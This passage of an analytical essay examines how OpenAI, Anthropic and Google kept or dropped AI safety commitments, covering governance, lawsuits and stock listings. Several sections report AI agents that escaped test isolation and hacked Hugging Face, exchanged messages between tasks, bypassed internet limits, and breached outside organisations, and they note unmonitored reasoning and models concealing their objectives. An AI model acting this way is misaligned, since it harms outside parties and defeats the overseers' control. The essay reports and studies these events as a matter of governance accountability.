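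In March 2019 the founders set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. The non-profit's board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole investment.

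OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money in the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, OpenAI said it had a cap so that it would not be tempted to pursue unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

Suppose the investor's stake has reached $1 billion, and a risky release has a 60% chance of tripling the company's value and a 40% chance of wiping it out. Without a cap, the release raises the expected value of his stake to $1.8 billion, so he favours it. With the cap, he can't get more than $1 billion, so the release lowers his expected payoff to $600 million and he opposes it. But the cap has little effect while returns are far below it.

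OpenAI took outside investment openly, which meets the first of the four tests for a reasonable change of purpose. But once it had investors, it needed to generate a return. In 2019 OpenAI said that it was focusing exclusively on new technology and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. It began selling access to its models the following year.

### The board dismisses Altman

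On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The 2019 structure was meant to preserve this kind of power. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back in under a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

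The crisis left the board's legal powers unchanged, but the directors had found that they could not dismiss Altman without risking the loss of almost all of OpenAI's employees. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory of resource dependence predicts this, because the employees and Microsoft supplied the skills and computing that OpenAI could not do without. Many employees also had a financial reason to support Altman, as they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Money was probably not their only motive, since the board had given them almost no explanation for dismissing him.

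It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety have a reason to dismiss him even if no particular product worries them.

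### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The promise was less generous than it may sound, because it was based on OpenAI's computing power in mid-2023. If the company's total doubled every year, the same amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. OpenAI could have kept its promise while using nearly all its new computing power for other things.

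People who spoke to Fortune's Jeremy Kahn in May 2024 said that the team's computing budget never came close to the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. They also said the leadership had never explained how it would spread the promised amount over the four years, so OpenAI could have argued that most of it was still to come.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but few people were better placed to know how much computing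 power his team had received.

Superalignment is one of the stronger pieces of evidence against OpenAI, because the company had promised the team a specific amount of computing power, which was scarce and which its products also needed. But the claim that OpenAI gave the team less than it promised depends on anonymous sources and on Leike. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power the team received each month.

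### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the money would turn into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure with no cap on profits. This looks like funders changing an organisation, although OpenAI's leaders may have wanted the change anyway because it would make raising money easier.

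OpenAI's original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI had its headquarters, and Delaware, where it was incorporated, could challenge the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case were "all of humanity".

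In April 2025 a group of non-profits, foundations and labour leaders asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the assets of OpenAI's non-profit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said they had serious misconceptions about its charitable focus. By then OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control, after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

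In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions, which include the following:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
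- The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only the Foundation.
- The company must publish the Charter, along with a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit, owns about 26% of the company and Microsoft owns about 27%, but only the Foundation can choose the directors. Gioino therefore confuses ownership with control when he writes that the non-profit gave up 74% of its control. A bigger weakness in the Foundation's control is that its board can give up the power to choose directors, provided it first gives California 21 days' notice.

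OpenAI no longer has a profit cap. In 2023 it argued that the cap protected the public by making it less tempting to release something dangerous. Directors must ignore shareholders' interests in matters of safety, which forbids them to act on that temptation. But somebody has to enforce this rule, and much depends on which decisions count as matters of safety. OpenAI has not published how it interprets that.

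In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, called the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but much better than the first plan. In a later review (2026), the group found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to help it oversee the company. Kolter was still the only director who did not sit on both boards. Two directors who joined in July 2026 ran companies that were significant customers of OpenAI. The deadline for a second independent director was some weeks away.

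The same review reports evidence in OpenAI's favour. Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. These delays are good evidence that the committee has some real power, though it would help to know how long they lasted and what they cost.

### Did OpenAI drop its promises?

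News reports have accused OpenAI of deleting two of its old commitments, and both accusations are partly right. The first concerns the word "safely". American charities have to describe their mission in a yearly tax filing, and OpenAI's used to refer to AI that "safely benefits humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* points out that the word was missing from the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025.

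Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared all the filings from 2016 onwards:

| Filing for | What it said about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI technology | Yes |
| 2021 | OpenAI aims to develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and AI should "safely" benefit humanity | Yes |
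| 2024 | Nothing | No |

OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, where it had been for only two years. Gioino writes that the word appeared in every earlier filing, but her own list of the wordings contradicts this. The latest filing is, however, the first not to mention safe AI in any form.

The new mission statement is almost identical to the one in the 2018 Charter, where the next sentence commits OpenAI to trying to build safe AGI. Ebrahim worries that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission leaves it out. But the 2025 conditions mention safety explicitly and bind the directors more firmly than a phrase on a tax form could.

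The missing words about financial return matter more. Deleting them made the statement more honest, since OpenAI had kept them in its filings for years after it took on investors. That delay is a good example of Perrow's point that official goals change more slowly than real ones.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted OpenAI's founding announcement the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". In the version now on OpenAI's website, that phrase ends at "as possible". OpenAI may have edited the page later, or it may have sent out two versions at the time.

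The second accusation is that OpenAI has abandoned its promise to assist a safer rival. Euronews (2026) reported this in April, when Altman published new principles that left the promise out. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a promise to pause together, which is much easier to keep than the earlier promise to let a rival win.

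OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the old promise, however. The Charter was still on its website in September 2026, and the agreement with California requires the company to publish it. But publishing the Charter does not show that OpenAI is preparing to keep the promise, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to explain how it would keep it.

Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have something he would call AGI by the end of the year, and Anthropic's models were about as capable as OpenAI's. If Anthropic is a safety-conscious project, the condition for OpenAI's promise to stop competing may be close to being met, or already met. TheWrap reported that when Altman was asked in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, so it can keep competing without openly breaking its promise.

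### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million before leaving its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the charity into a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

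The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May a jury of nine decided unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported its finding, which she accepted, and dismissed the claims.

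The jury thus made no decision about whether anyone had broken a charitable trust. Both sides have claimed more than this. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the facts were that OpenAI was a mission-driven non-profit, while Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* describes the position more accurately in its title. Musk said he would appeal. (The appeal in the headline of International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* is in a separate case about trade secrets, which Musk's company xAI brought.)

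The trial could not have settled the safety question. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, because the case was about a charitable trust. She also called it ironic that Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

Evidence from the trial showed that by 2017 the founders, including Musk, were arguing about how to raise the billions they needed and whether he would control any company they created to do it. This suggests that the need for money was real, and that Musk's objection was at least partly about who would be in charge. The evidence also showed how much some people had gained. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion. Altman has no direct stake, but Musk's lawyers said he owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies such as Helion Energy, several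 of which had later made large deals with OpenAI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person had told them to. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

OpenAI had received several warnings, according to Not For Private Gain, whose timeline draws heavily on the company's own reports:

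1. In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but nobody understood how serious this was.
2. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the hacking test and advised that stopping the test "was not required".
3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack.

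The company had stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems it used internally, but the programs that monitor agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. It discovered that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July matter most, because on both occasions OpenAI could have stopped and chose to continue. One employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while", and staff may have come to see misbehaving agents as a routine nuisance, as NASA did with the foam that fell off space shuttles. That would be normalisation of deviance, which can happen without anyone putting profit first. To allow for hindsight bias, we would also need to know how many similar alerts the responders handled that spring and how many turned out to be harmless.

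### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, whose control of the company he had accepted as a safeguard a year earlier. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It blames the attack on a company culture that put growth and fast model development ahead of safety.

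No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If correct, the figure is striking, but its significance depends on how many tests the company ran and what it counted as a loss of control. An agent briefly reaching a forbidden website is much less serious than hundreds of agents attacking another company.

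Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that he had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

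OpenAI disputes the allegations. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into outside organisations' systems, which supports his point about other companies. But if competition is pushing all of them to test dangerous models too hastily, Bonta's claim about OpenAI could still be true.

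The claim about culture is the hardest to prove, because carelessness could have produced the same decisions. Messages from June and July might settle it. If managers kept the tests running to meet a release date, Bonta would be largely right. If they thought the problem was minor, OpenAI could still be negligent, but growth would explain less of what went wrong.

### What OpenAI has given up for safety

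OpenAI has also made decisions that cost it time or money, and these count for more if it made them before anyone was harmed.

| Decision | Cost to OpenAI | Before or after the July 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays to models | Not public | Before |
| Engineers moved to security | A quarter of its production engineers, for an unknown time | After |
| Share offering postponed | Unclear, possibly small | After |
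| August training pause | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | After |
| September pause | Most work on its most capable models, for an unknown time | After |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | A release planned for October | After, but before the public had the model |

According to TheWrap, Brockman said that OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August. This was a substantial sacrifice, because those engineers could otherwise have been working on products. But almost any company would strengthen its security after its own systems had attacked a neighbour, so the move is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the attack.

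The postponed share offering is even weaker evidence. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June, and in September Altman ruled one out for 2026. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as saying that the moment would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". It might also have been a bad time to ask investors for a high price. OpenAI's annualised revenue had just grown by 20% in one month, so it could probably afford to wait.

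Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reports that Altman is willing to let the shares fall and to grow revenue more slowly than the company could. He can't show that he means it until OpenAI has public shareholders.

OpenAI gave up more by delaying training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it explained that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It did so partly because its new model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The pause came after the attack on Hugging Face but before Astra had gone to customers.

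Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for this, but objects that the company was supposed to add safeguards for critical models to the framework before it had such a model. OpenAI classed Astra as critical at the start of September without having made that update, and had already restarted the large run. It did adopt new protections for Astra, including stronger isolation and monitoring, but the critics complain that it improvised them for a model it had already built.

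OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any other work in which they used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This response was much more cautious than the one in July, even though the incident was much smaller. In July, OpenAI had resumed hacking tests three days after agents crashed a server.

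The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is probably its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This model had not harmed outsiders, and OpenAI's rivals were releasing new ones. By then, however, OpenAI was under investigation in California, and another escape would have been very expensive, so caution may also have made commercial sense. It would be more telling to see whether the company waits for a version that passes the same tests or makes the tests easier.

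## What happened to safety commitments at Anthropic and Google?

Anthropic's seven founders knew OpenAI's promises well because they had all worked there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter. They founded Anthropic in 2021 because they feared that OpenAI was not on course to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google came to AI safety by buying a laboratory whose founders had set conditions on the sale. Both companies later withdrew a prominent commitment and gave competition as a reason.

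### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into safety levels, much as biologists sort dangerous germs. Each level required its own precautions. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If its models improved faster than its precautions, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". (Scaling here means training more powerful models.)

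The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 needed the third level of precautions, so it applied those precautions before releasing the model. But the company never announced that the policy had made it pause training.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a "significant lead" over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for its safety work.

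Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In 2023 it had hoped that rivals and governments would follow its example. OpenAI and Google published similar policies, but governments did little. Anthropic also said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest security without government help. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

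These difficulties are real, but Anthropic could have made the argument about rivals in 2023. It already expected other companies to build powerful AI regardless, and made the pledge anyway. By 2026, keeping the pledge was more likely to require a sacrifice. Investors had also put another $30 billion into the company less than two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, though the timing doesn't show that they asked for the change.

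Anthropic had also been widening its exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. A revision in October 2024 said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

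In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead. Version 3.0 comes close to making this behavior a rule, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. The simple game of care and haste supports the company's reasoning about acting alone, but Gan's model suggests that a pause by one company would still achieve something.

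### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes who could hold it to its promises. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Different groups have different powers:

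- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, and can remove, a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company.
- The seven founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. This lets them choose the remaining directors.
- Ordinary shareholders have most of the other votes, but can never outvote the founders on general matters.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The share expires about three years after the number of founders at the company drops below three, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the share expires.

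The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that its power over the board would grow gradually. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* soon objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under unpublished terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later described a partial safeguard in the company's charter. Changing the trust's powers through the charter required the votes of at least 75% of the board as well as shareholders' approval. Once the trust had chosen three of five directors, the other two could not have reached 75% without them.

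NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust now appoints four of seven directors, and that it can be dissolved only if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Mowshowitz instead writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The difference matters because employees depend on the company for their jobs and much of their wealth, while outside shareholders mostly have only money at stake. In either case, if all seven founders must agree, any one of them could save the trust by siding with it.

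Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that Anthropic's founders and employees might unite against its trustees in a dispute over delaying a model for further tests. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried customers and investors at the time that it could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had discussed the trust with Anthropic while the company was designing it, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine it happening there too.

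The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as Israel said, but the directors it elects form a majority of the board, and a board can normally replace a chief executive. OpenAI's directors had that power too, and a different share structure would not have stopped the company's staff from threatening to leave.

The trustees would also have to want to intervene. Anthropic says it chooses them for their expertise in a wide range of areas, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in 2026. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF* similarly objects that at least one director the trust appointed has no visible focus on extreme risks. A director who has run a large company may be better than an AI researcher at standing up to a chief executive, but needs someone else to explain which risks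 justify doing so.

Under Anthropic's earlier rules, the board approved changes to the scaling policy after consulting the trust. No trustee is publicly known to have objected to dropping the pause pledge. The trustees may have found the company's reasons convincing, in which case the trust worked as intended but still did not protect the promise that outsiders cared about most.

### The stock market listing

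Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The public sale alone was the largest in history. The share price reached about $115 before closing at $97.17. At that price the company was worth nearly $1.3 trillion, or about $1.75 trillion including shares promised to employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?*.

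Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. Anthropic also told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve that purpose. The Los Angeles Times column compares the purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which it says commercial impulses arguably overcame.

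These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic hid its intentions, so they give the founders some freedom to put safety first but don't oblige them to do so. The filing also describes safety and advanced capability as "mutually reinforcing", and a company that believes this will see fewer conflicts between the two. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

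Ordinary shareholders can't remove the directors, but they can push down the share price by selling. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that the founders together owned about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the first day, so a safety decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cost each of them over $2 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, which would reduce their personal losses. But the pledge is voluntary, and the founders may also care a great deal about how much their charities can spend.

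Suppliers put steadier pressure on Anthropic than shareholders do. The Los Angeles Times column puts the company's non-cancellable commitments for chips and data centres at roughly $500 billion, some of them running for ten years. Even if all of them were spread evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $1 billion a week. During a pause, it could use idle training machines to serve customers, but only if it had enough customers. Amazon and Google, two of the largest suppliers, also own nearly 15% and about 13% of the company, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect such companies to have influence whatever the voting rules.

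When trading opened, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe. Unlike version 3.0, that promise has no exception for competitors. It also depends on how well the company can judge safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points to a warning in the filing that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives.

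### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic has made at least one choice that carried an obvious risk to its business. It had let American defence and intelligence agencies use Claude through Palantir, a defence contractor, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Talks collapsed in February 2026. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

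Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to hear the case again.

The contract was worth a little over 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, so the larger risk was that other customers would leave. In October, the prospectus still warned that they might delay purchases or demand extra protection. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but nobody could be sure in February that it would, so the refusal is good evidence that the company will accept a serious commercial risk for a principle. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asked NPR how working with Palantir on tools for military targeting fits Anthropic's mission at all, which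 is a reasonable question about what work it will refuse.

The dispute is weaker evidence about the race to build stronger models. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same week that it held out against the Pentagon. A commitment to stop training can make the company fall behind its competitors, which is a different risk from losing a customer over limits on how that customer uses Claude.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos because tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, and kept Mythos for selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, credited the trust and the founders for the delay but noted that it came when they felt they were ahead. The delay therefore fits version 3.0, which promises caution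 when Anthropic has a lead.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that one model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external hacking tests and, for several weeks, paused some training in higher-risk simulated environments, where models learn by trial and error.

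Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, so losing time to the pauses probably hurt it. That makes the pauses better evidence than the delay of Mythos. But they came after the harm, and Anthropic lost less ground by pausing because OpenAI was pausing some of its own training in the same month. Judging Anthropic's earlier conduct would require knowing what its staff noticed between April and July, and whether anyone suggested stopping the tests.

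### Jacob Coxon resigns

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He warned that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested. Resigning therefore cost him money, which is evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

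According to the report, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in response to Coxon. This was unusually open, since a chief executive could have dismissed one departing employee as mistaken. It also shifted the question, because Coxon had criticised Anthropic's own actions, and most of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and governments.

METR, which had evaluated Anthropic, later found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Amodei told CNBC that the company could now drive at 200 miles an hour, up from 60, but was choosing 90 and using the difference to do the work properly. METR's finding doesn't contradict him, since a company can speed up and still go slower than it could. But outsiders can't check how much Anthropic is holding back until it discloses which training runs it delayed and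 for how long.

### DeepMind's conditions

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the founders' request, Google also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board.

In *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence*, Hal Hodson (2019) reported that the parties also signed a confidential agreement giving the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever refused anything.

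DeepMind's founders were the people best placed to enforce the promise, but after the 2014 sale they worked for Google. A founder who thought Google had broken it would have had to challenge his own employer, which also paid for his research.

DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a firmer guarantee. In *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, Parmy Olson (2021) reported that they wanted a separate legal structure, like those non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives was to oversee DeepMind's work.

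DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt to it. Google has not explained its refusal in detail, but few companies would cover such losses for years and then give up control of the results. Anthropic's founders avoided this position by keeping voting control when they took other companies' money. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to speed up its work. Hassabis led the combined group, which gave him more influence over Google's AI, but DeepMind was no longer a separate laboratory.

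### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to pursue certain applications, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed that list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika (2025) gave the company's reasons in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*: countries were competing for leadership in AI, democracies should lead, and companies that share democratic values should work with governments to support national security. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

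Someone can reasonably believe that democracies need good weapons, and opinions on this had shifted since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Google's rivals were also already pursuing defence work. In late 2024, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, OpenAI partnered with a weapons maker, and Anthropic made its agreement with Palantir. If Google had kept its old list, it would have left this business to them.

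Even so, Google replaced a rule against making weapons, which outsiders could check, with one requiring "appropriate" oversight. The new rule is hard to break because what counts as appropriate is a matter of opinion. Hassabis had also changed his position, having helped to obtain a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind.

A broken promise alone doesn't make this a priority inversion, because Google was not founded to make AI safe. Avoiding weapons was a limit it placed on its business. The term fits DeepMind better, because its founders had treated that limit as a condition of selling the company to Google.

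### Late safety reports

Google has also faced complaints about when it publishes its safety test results. In 2023 it agreed with the White House to publish reports on significant new models, and in Seoul in May 2024 it made further promises about openness. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published the first safety document for the model, a short one, 22 days later, on 16 April.

Google replied that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a full report when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the experimental version, so calling it experimental did not reduce their exposure to anything the tests had missed. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google told TIME that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute,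 a government testing body, only after releasing it.

The three-week delay matters because a safety report is most useful to outsiders before release, when they could still object. The delay was short, though, and there is no sign that it hurt anyone. If launch dates are fixed and report dates are flexible, reports will tend to be late whenever staff are busy, even if nobody decides that safety comes second. This resembles priority inversion in computing more than a deliberate change in priorities, and Google could fix it by refusing to release a model until its report is ready.

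### What made the promises give way

| Promise | What happened | Main pressure | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would pause if its precautions fell behind | Withdrawn in 2026 unless it has a significant lead | Rivals, with little regulation to restrain them | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic would refuse two military uses | Kept so far | The US government | The board |
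| An ethics board would control DeepMind's most powerful AI | DeepMind's bid for a firmer guarantee failed | Dependence on Google's money | DeepMind's founders, as Google employees |
| Google would not build AI weapons | Withdrawn in 2025 | Rivals and governments | Google's controlling shareholders; staff could only protest |
| Google would report on new models' safety | First report on one model came 22 days late | Probably the pace of releases | Governments, without legal force |

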